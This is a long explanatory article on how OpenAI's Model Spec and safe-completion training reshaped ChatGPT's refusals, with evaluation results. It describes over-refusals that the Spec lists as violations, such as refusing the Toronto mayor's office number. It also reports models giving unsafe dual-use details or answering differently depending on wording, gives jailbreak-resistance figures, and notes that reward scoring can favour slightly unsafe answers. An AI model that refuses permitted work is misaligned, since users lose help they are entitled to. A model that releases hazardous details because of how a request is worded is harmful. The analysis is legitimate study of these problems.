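# How OpenAI's Model Spec and later policies reframed ChatGPT refusals

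## How the written rules on refusals changed from 2024 to 2026

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave, including when they should refuse a request. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and has revised it several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. The company narrowed some of its stated grounds for refusing, made others stricter, and began to treat needless refusals as a breach of the rules. The rules could be read as an attempt to prevent harm, to respect users' freedom, or to protect OpenAI from lawsuits and bad publicity.

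### Refusals and over-refusals

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines some or all of what the user asked for. A hard refusal, the bluntest form, offers no alternative ("I can't help with that"). A language model learns from a vast body of text, some of it dangerous, and further training then makes it follow instructions. Unless developers also train it to refuse, it will tend to follow harmful instructions too. This training uses examples and feedback rather than fixed commands. People write or compare sample replies, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft, said the company planned to use the document as guidance for the people who write and compare these replies.

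A model seldom has information about the person behind a request. OpenAI illustrated this problem with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A scammer may ask for a batch of them to send out, but a security company may ask for the same batch to train its filters, and refusing both requests would block the company's legitimate work.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered without harm. The second version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes many such refusals as examples of what a model should not do. One user types "legal insider trading", a real and regulated practice, and gets an apology and a warning about crime. Another asks for the mayor of Toronto's office number and is told that the model cannot share private information. A third wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal, and the model won't translate the question. These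 users lose some time and an answer they could have found elsewhere. OpenAI also warned of a larger harm, that a model's habit of avoiding a topic in every conversation "may shut out some viewpoints from public life".

### The May 2024 draft

The first draft contained three kinds of guidance. Objectives were broad aims to help the developer and the user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. Rules were firm instructions meant to keep the model safe and lawful. Defaults described how the model should act unless asked to do otherwise, for instance by assuming good intentions, asking a question when a task was unclear, or expressing uncertainty.

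The 2024 Model Spec had six rules, which required the model to follow the chain of command (the order in which instructions take priority), comply with the law, withhold hazardous information, respect creators' rights, protect people's privacy, and avoid not-safe-for-work content. Every rule except the first gave the model a reason to refuse. OpenAI let developers and users decide anything the rules didn't cover.

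OpenAI illustrated the rule on legality with two prompts. In the first, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal reply is a hard refusal. In the second, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal reply lists them, and a refusal is treated as a mistake. OpenAI conceded that a thief could use the shopkeeper's list, but called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to the usage policies, which allow it to act against a user's account.

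The draft therefore made the answer depend heavily on the user's stated purpose, and it did little to stop a thief who claimed to own a shop. In February 2025 OpenAI kept the pair of examples but tightened it slightly by adding that the shopkeeper's list should leave out detailed instructions for carrying out the methods. The two users then differed in what they could safely receive as well as in what they said about themselves.

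### The February 2025 revision

OpenAI released the second version on 12 February 2025, with an announcement entitled OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and placed the text in the public domain. The chain of command, one rule among six in the draft, now organised the whole document. Every section of the Spec and every message in a conversation received a level of authority:

- **Platform.** Rules that no developer or user can override, together with OpenAI's own system messages.
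- **Developer.** Instructions from the businesses and programmers who build applications on OpenAI's models, plus some defaults that they can change.
- **User.** Instructions from the person in the conversation, plus defaults that give way only to an explicit request.
- **Guideline.** Weaker defaults that context alone can displace. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

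Quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone higher up grants it.

The model should first gather every instruction in the Spec and the conversation that might apply to a request. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level instruction, along with any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest. If two platform-level rules conflict, it should do nothing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a library application to print any book in full, and a user asks for one. The rule on creators' rights is a platform-level rule, so the model should decline despite the developer's instruction. In another, a "short and balding computer science professor" asks the model to roast him. The model should oblige because the rule against abuse is a user-level default, which his request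 overrides.

Under this scheme, OpenAI told the model, in a section called "Assume best intentions", to "never refuse a request" unless the chain of command requires it. OpenAI therefore labeled many of the sample refusals in the document as violations.

The Model Spec's reasons for refusing are mostly in a chapter called "Stay in bounds". OpenAI described the chapter as "fully covering all the reasons" for which it intends its models to refuse, but developers can add others. For example, a recipe application can turn away a question about sports news. OpenAI also acknowledged in the Spec that the public version may not include every detail, and it told the model to keep the company's non-public policies confidential. The chapter should therefore contain the general reason for a refusal, but perhaps not the detailed policy that decided a given case.

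The chapter has nineteen sections with an authority level, sixteen of them at platform level, compared with six rules in the draft. Some of the added sections only divide earlier rules more finely, and one is a permission. It allows the model to translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that the user has supplied, on the reasoning that translating a text adds little danger when the user already has it. But the revision did not loosen every rule.

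| Subject | May 2024 draft | February 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | One rule against promoting, facilitating or engaging in it | Two platform rules, one for the model's own conduct and one for help with illicit behaviour |
| Sexual and violent content | A rule against content not safe for work | A total ban only on sexual content involving minors; limits on erotica and gore that depend on context |
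| Hateful content | A default that discourages hate | A platform rule against it, with room for criticism and education |
| Assuming good intentions | A default | A platform rule |
| Persuasion | A default against trying to change anyone's mind | Persuasion on request, with a platform rule against targeted political manipulation |
| Legal, medical and financial questions | A default: inform, but give no regulated advice | Much the same, as a default that developers can change |

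In 2024 OpenAI used a single sentence to instruct the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Read strictly, this covered any answer that might help someone break a law. In 2025 OpenAI kept the heading "Comply with applicable laws" but limited the rule under it to what the model itself does or produces. It moved the guidance on helping lawbreakers to a separate section, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", where refusal depends mainly on what the user reveals about their intent.

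OpenAI illustrated that line with a geometry problem. If a user says they want help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. If a user only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should give the formula. OpenAI's stated reason for the refusal was that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose "would be an implicit endorsement". The refusal doesn't withhold anything dangerous, since the formula is in any school textbook. Where the intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should normally assume the best and answer. It must not question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse.

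Ambiguous requests gained from this rewriting. The would-be shoplifter did not, and still gets a refusal, now on the ground of his declared purpose.

For information hazards, the content of the answer determines whether the model refuses, and the user's purpose hardly matters. The model may describe methamphetamine in general terms, including its dangers and legal status, but it may not give anyone, even a historian, a recipe with quantities and temperatures. OpenAI thus used two tests for refusal at the same time, one based on what the user seems to want and the other on what the answer would contain.

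The best-known theme of the revision was what OpenAI called intellectual freedom. The company said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model does not cause significant harm. The Spec's section "No topic is off limits" treats refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, on the grounds that silence favours the status quo. The model should explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Elsewhere, the Spec says the model should argue on request that Stalin was a good leader, while acknowledging the millions who died under him.

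Two examples show the change in tone. In the 2024 draft, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply ends with "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In 2025, within nine months of that draft, OpenAI listed an almost identical sentence, about being entitled to an opinion, as a violation. The cases are not quite parallel, because the second user had written that taxes are bad and invited the model to change his mind.

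"No topic is off limits" has only guideline authority, the weakest level in the hierarchy. A developer can override it implicitly, just by building an application for some other purpose. A ChatGPT user can therefore rely on the principle much more than a customer talking to a company's support bot can.

### New levels and new values

OpenAI (2025) issued another version on 11 April 2025 with the same opening goals, including keeping what the company calls its licence to operate. Later changes that year mattered more for refusals. By the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) had split the platform level into root-level and system-level rules. Root-level rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies it contains, and not even OpenAI's own system messages can override them. Only OpenAI may vary system-level rules, for instance by product or by the user's age. The same model can therefore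 properly give a teenager and an adult different answers to the same question, and neither the user nor the developer can override this.

The October 2025 text also opened with a set of "red-line principles", in which OpenAI committed never to let its models facilitate grave harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance. For ChatGPT, it added a promise that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which favours answering. The February text had described requests that call for "refusal or extra caution", and the October text changed this phrase to "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy.

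OpenAI also had some evidence of where the public disagreed with its rules. In a public-input study, it compared people's preferences among replies with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings based on the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Spec sets limits on the first two.

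OpenAI substantially changed the Model Spec in the version of 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, attributes the changes to the fact that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company organised the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed most of the detailed style advice, added a section on using context such as past conversations, and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

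The text on refusals changed much less. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement mentions no new or withdrawn grounds for refusal. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found that the red-line principles had not changed and the chain of command was fundamentally the same.

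Mowshowitz noticed a shift in how OpenAI explains the purpose of root-level rules. The new explanation puts less weight on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information. He thinks this is a mistake, though he adds that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The shift probably has little effect on actual refusals, because privacy and legality had been grounds for refusal that could not be overridden since February 2025.

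Two additions affect refusals indirectly. Under the first, GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly, which matters more as models work as agents. The second covers requests the user seems likely to regret, such as sending an angry email. GPT may raise the concern and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. An earlier chatbot might have refused instead of warning the user. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases, which is a real weakness because the document sets its boundaries largely by example.

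### The document and the models

These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company has consistently acknowledged a gap between them and actual behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training can cover every situation users create, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new setting. The Spec also covers only the model, while ChatGPT as a product includes monitoring and policy enforcement, so a request may be blocked for reasons unrelated to the model's own judgement.

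On the same day, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a test of the gap between the Spec and models' behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 and similar models helped to write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each. Every prompt has a short note on what counts as compliance, and the team checked these notes against sample replies that people had already labelled. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median score of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

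GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied with the rules in 72% of cases. The reasoning model o3 reached 80% and GPT-5 Instant 82%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, ahead of the later GPT-5.3 Instant (84%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%). Guo and Wolfe attribute the rise partly to real improvement and partly to judging older models by rules written after their training.

These figures are only a rough guide to refusals. They cover the whole Spec, from copyright to prose style, and a model can fail a prompt by refusing too much or by helping too much, so an overall score of 89% is compatible with either habit. The prompts average fewer than three per clause, are all text, and resemble everyday use rather than attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight them by importance or by how often such requests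 occur. The top-scoring model was also the grader. The team's checks against human labels only partly address this problem, since a model may overlook the same errors when grading that it made when replying. Evidence from outside the company could help, but *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in what is available.

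## OpenAI's harm-prevention case and the safe-completion method

The harm-prevention reading of OpenAI's rules holds that a refusal is justified when an answer would enable harm, and that judging the answer is safer than guessing at the user's intentions. A would-be bomb-maker can say he is preparing a fireworks display, and a thief can say he owns a shop. The model cannot check these claims, but it can control what its answer contains. If nothing in the answer would help a bomb-maker, it matters far less whether the user lied.

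This would also explain why the rules became looser and stricter at the same time. A model that judges its answers can discuss methamphetamine with almost anyone, but it must withhold instructions for making it, even from a historian.

### One question in two wordings

Before GPT-5, OpenAI relied on refusal training, which teaches a model to judge a request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who developed safe completion, accept in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that refusal training works well against openly malicious requests. They argue that it works badly for dual-use requests, where the answer could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose and the user's intent is unclear. Such requests are common in biology and computer security. Under refusal training, policy writers could either have the model refuse every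 question about a subject such as virology or accept that some of its answers would be dangerous.

OpenAI's main example is about lighting fireworks from a distance. One prompt, worded like an engineering exercise, asks for the specifications of an electrical circuit that would ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. A blunter prompt begins "Tell me how to light" the same material and requests the same specifications. The reasoning model o3, trained with refusal training, answered the first prompt in full, with figures and a parts list, but answered the second with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In its hidden reasoning, o3 treated the first as a request for technical calculations and the second as a request for help with an explosive device.

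According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the announcement accompanying the paper, o3 "over-rotates on intent". But o3 may have reacted to phrasing instead, since neither prompt states a purpose.

GPT-5 would not give the specifications even for the engineering version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, licensed technicians and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a template of the circuit with the numbers left out. The new method was stricter in this case, since o3 would have given a professional with a display to run a usable answer. Yuan and colleagues do not print GPT-5's answer to the blunt version, so the example does not show whether GPT-5 was also more consistent than o3.

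### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating good examples. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has its own written policy. OpenAI attaches the policy to the prompt, has a reasoning model consult it and answer, and uses another model to filter out answers that break the policy. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

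With deliberative alignment, the model had to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives it three possible responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, if the policy restricts the content without banning it, which means general guidance with no operational detail;
- a refusal with redirection, if the model cannot safely meet any part of the request, which means a short reason and some constructive alternatives.

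In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines to advise on this, points out that it is illegal, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model now produces its own answers, and two graders score each of them. One grader scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline, minor breaches. The other scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn this score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else. The reward is the product of the two scores:

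*r = h × s*

Suppose the model tries four answers to a dual-use question. These invented scores show how the formula behaves:

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Full compliance, with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Borderline answer, with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| High-level answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

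The high-level answer gets the highest reward. Full compliance gets none, however useful it is, because OpenAI multiplies the scores and its safety score is zero. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, full compliance would have got 1.0, almost as much as the hard refusal's 1.1. The hard refusal is perfectly safe but gets little reward, so training pushes the model towards offering the user something more.

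The formula can still favor an answer that slightly breaches the policy. If the borderline answer had scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would have been 0.63, higher than the high-level answer's. How closely a model keeps to the policy therefore depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes minor breaches. A dangerous answer that the grader mistakes for a safe one can receive the maximum reward.

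### What counts as enabling harm

OpenAI wrote a new definition of an unsafe answer about illicit behaviour for the graders to use. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that asked for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or that looked too much like such a request. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, ideas and the disclosure of sensitive data can all do this. If a user asks which methods work best for car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of the well-known ones.

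The user's intent still matters when it is plain. If someone writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should politely refuse, even if the policy would otherwise allow information that general. Yuan and colleagues give no reason for this exception. In the Model Spec's geometry example, OpenAI's reason was that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Preventing harm could be another reason, since a declared attacker is more likely than other users to act on even general information. But the exception does not cover people who hide their plans, who were the starting point of the argument for judging answers.

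The October 2025 Model Spec takes a similar approach to dangerous information. Besides recipes, OpenAI wants the model to leave out calculations and "strategic insights" that could add to the risk. In one example, a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. In the ideal reply, the model declines to give instructions for weapons, then offers to explain how engineers in fields like robotics and consumer electronics approach remote activation. The example is odd because the offer is of little use to an attacker, and it's hard to imagine an honest user who asked that question and wanted this answer.

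In a better example, a company that hopes to partner with another firm asks for a list of that firm's employees, with their home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. Handing over that data would break the privacy rule, but OpenAI also labels a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" a violation. The ideal reply withholds the private data and suggests a proper way to start talks with the other firm.

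The Spec still includes hard refusals. In one example, a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous biological agent into a larger quantity. The ideal reply is a one-sentence refusal, which OpenAI notes is suited to malicious intent. OpenAI blacked out parts of the request, so readers cannot tell how openly the user expressed that intent. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version still lists harmful instructions from users or developers as one of three main sources of risk.

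### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour and the rest hate, erotica or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

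OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled its small o4-mini model, and the two models were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. People actually used both of these models, but GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable than o3, so its results can't all be attributed to the new training.

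In the controlled pair, safe completion made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about as safe on the others. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every kind of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But on malicious requests for illicit help, which matter most for harm prevention, the controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

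Helpfulness also rose on every kind of prompt. In the controlled pair, it rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a full point on the four-point scale. This doesn't necessarily mean the model helped more with harmful requests, because only safe answers counted. A model could gain a point just by refusing more informatively, since a hard refusal scores 1 and a reply with some safety advice scores 2.

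The researchers had a model grade the severity of unsafe answers without showing it OpenAI's policy. The safe-completion models' failures tended to be milder. The researchers also used a separate set of 620 prompts about dangerous biology, including some that only looked dangerous, to test for over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, the models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. The grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderate or high in severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they show how severe each model's failures were, not how often it failed.

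Human reviewers also rated answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, which Yuan and colleagues drew at random from the larger collection. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
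| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair, and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. However, helpfulness improved much more than safety, and reviewers still considered about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe.

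Most questions to ChatGPT went to a faster model than GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5. The faster model also had safe-completion training, with mixed results. In a demanding test based on realistic conversations, it did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on illicit requests, an improvement that OpenAI credits to safe completion. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI judged the sexual violations to be low in severity.

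The fast model was also no better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, it avoided unsafe output 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking reached 99.5%, but o3 had already reached 98.5% with refusal training.

### Testing the claim from outside

In most of these results, "safe" means that an answer complied with OpenAI's own policy. If the policy allows something that helps criminals, a model can provide it and still get a perfect score. Guo and Wolfe's tests of the Model Spec have the same limitation.

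The human ratings are the best check on this, because the reviewers applied their own idea of harm and still favoured safe completion. But OpenAI recruited them for their record on knowledge work, so they may not have recognised a detail that a bomb-maker was missing. The severity grader did not see the policy either, but the published severity results cover only answers already judged unsafe under it. None of the experiments tracked what users did with the answers.

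In July 2026, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Korea University published an independent test, *OpenSafeIntent*. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of a request about the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one. Keeping the task the same lets the researchers check whether a model adjusts its help to the user's apparent purpose. They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to grade the answers.

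The test has its own weaknesses. GPT-5.4 itself generated the prompts, and each is a single message, whereas a real user can draw out details over a long conversation. The grader matched human raters least well on dual-use prompts, which matter most here. The researchers also reached GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service rather than ChatGPT, where OpenAI's monitoring might have caught some of the bad answers.

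GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, as OpenAI's reward does. It scored 0.56 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.42. Its average safety was only comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, but it was more likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task. Like the human ratings, these results are better evidence that OpenAI's models are useful than that they are unusually safe.

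Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the topic requested | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. This is awkward for OpenAI, which describes a safe completion as general guidance without operational detail. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an answer with the steps removed can still reveal how something works and where it is weak. Consistent with this, the models were less reliably safe when a prompt asked for an explanation or troubleshooting than when it asked for a plan or procedure.

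Changing the task worked much better. GPT-5 did something like this when it offered the fireworks user a checklist for suppliers, and the result makes the Spec's strange reply to the bomb request easier to understand. The percentages are averages over 20 models, most of them from other companies. The models may also have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts, which would make such answers look worse than they are. Even so, a model may help with a harmful request without giving specifics.

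The wording of a request also still affected whether the models answered safely. Across the five phrasings of a dual-use request, the models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe ones in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. GPT-5.4 showed the same sensitivity to wording that the fireworks example had exposed in o3. Its safe answers were almost equally useful across phrasings, but some phrasings led it to give unsafe ones.

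The researchers then asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. Some models often replied that no caution was needed. GPT-5.4 more often said that a limited answer or a refusal was appropriate, although it had given unsafe details when answering the same prompts. A clearer policy would therefore probably help GPT-5.4 less than training it to follow its own judgement as it writes an answer.

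## The user-freedom case and Altman's promise to adults

Preventing harm cannot justify every refusal. An adult who asks a chatbot for an explicit love story breaks no law in most countries and endangers nobody else. Critics call refusing such a request paternalistic, since the company overrides a competent adult's choice either for that person's own good or out of disapproval. According to the user-freedom reading, OpenAI came to share this criticism and rewrote its rules to leave more decisions to users.

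### OpenAI's arguments against paternalism

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and said it wanted to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. People do not usually have to justify a lawful use of a tool. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI considers it a violation to open with ethical questions instead. Tobacco is harmful, but the business is legal, and OpenAI leaves the decision to enter it to the user.

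OpenAI also doubts that it should judge which instructions are good for society. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, it said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to solve this problem, because people disagree about values and intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs are right.

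OpenAI's reach adds to the case for user freedom. The company expects AI to become as basic as internet infrastructure, so it says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where the broad range of users and developers needs them. The comparison is loose, since an internet provider carries other people's words and ChatGPT composes its own. In that respect ChatGPT is more like a publisher, and few people would call a publisher paternalistic for turning down a lawful book. But few publishers have hundreds of millions of customers, so ChatGPT's refusals can affect far more people.

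OpenAI can't avoid moral judgement altogether. It chose the rules that nobody can override and the defaults that most users will never change, and it concedes that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is a matter of values. Its argument therefore supports having few moral rules and publishing them so that people can object, rather than having none.

### The rule on erotica

Erotica is a good test of this position because a fictional story written for an adult involves no third party. The October 2025 Spec bars it at system level, except in scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts where such material is appropriate. The wording dates from early 2025, when users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, immediately disagreed about whether it allowed or banned explicit material. The exception for creative work makes the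 rule hard to interpret, since almost any erotic story could qualify.

OpenAI said in the Spec that it was exploring a "grown-up mode", which many users and developers had requested after the first draft. Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism* quotes the passage. OpenAI hoped to allow erotica and gore in "age-appropriate contexts" while still strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes (faked images of real people) and revenge porn.

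The system level suits such a plan because OpenAI can lift the rule on accounts it believes belong to adults. OpenAI could then introduce a grown-up mode without changing the Spec.

The rule also fits poorly with what OpenAI says its hard rules are for, which is mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. An erotic story for a consenting adult involves none of these. The most plausible justification is that OpenAI often can't tell whether the user is an adult. If that is the reason for refusing, better age checks would remove much of it.

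### What Altman promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the general policy on 16 September 2025 in an essay called *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that these three aims conflict, and that OpenAI would put safety ahead of freedom and privacy for teenagers. For adults, he cited the company's internal motto, "Treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt by default, but should if an adult asks. It should not normally explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. It should do neither for teenagers, even for creative writing. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* also describes Altman's view that OpenAI should not block certain fiction for verified adults.

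On 14 October Altman made the promise specific. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most of the restrictions. In December it would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". He also promised a ChatGPT that would act like a friend if the user wanted it to.

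The announcement departed less from existing policy than the reaction suggested. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building on the latest Model Spec, which had already relaxed the rules on sexual and violent material in February.

The next day, after criticism from the investor Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to R-rated films, which society keeps from children without banning them for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He also repeated that minors would have stricter rules, that ChatGPT would respond differently to people in a mental health crisis, and that OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others. He said the company would try to help users reach their long-term goals "without being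 paternalistic".

Two months earlier, Altman had told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, his example of a feature that would raise growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goals. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can decline to build a seductive character and still let an adult ask for an erotic story. But Altman's promise of a human-like friend on request narrowed the difference between such a character and what ChatGPT would offer.

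Altman's limits for minors and for people in crisis also depend on knowing who is asking. Safe completion, which judges the answer instead of the user, doesn't help because the same love story is acceptable for one reader but not for another.

### Age prediction and verification

OpenAI uses both age prediction and age verification, in which users provide evidence of their age. Age prediction estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and presented it as a way to protect teenagers and to "treat adults like adults". If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies the teenage safeguards. According to a news report carried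 by LexisNexis, an adult whom the system misjudges can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

Any such system will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Treating every doubtful account as a child's lets fewer children through but denies access to more adults. Altman chose this cautious approach in his September essay, and said that OpenAI might also ask for an identity document in some cases or countries. He admitted that adults would lose some privacy. They therefore had to prove their age to a company to get the freedom he offered.

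The safeguards have become stricter. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that under these principles the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, among other things, and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there are credible signs of risk. In August 2026 the company began to roll out ChatGPT for Teens to every under-18 user it could detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

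Cuban objected to the October promise because he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough". Early tests gave him some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* describes persistent accuracy problems with age prediction, and OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, warns that failures could expose millions of minors to explicit content. Even a small error rate could affect very large numbers. If 20 million teenagers used ChatGPT (an invented figure) and the system mistook one in twenty for an adult, a million would get the adult version.

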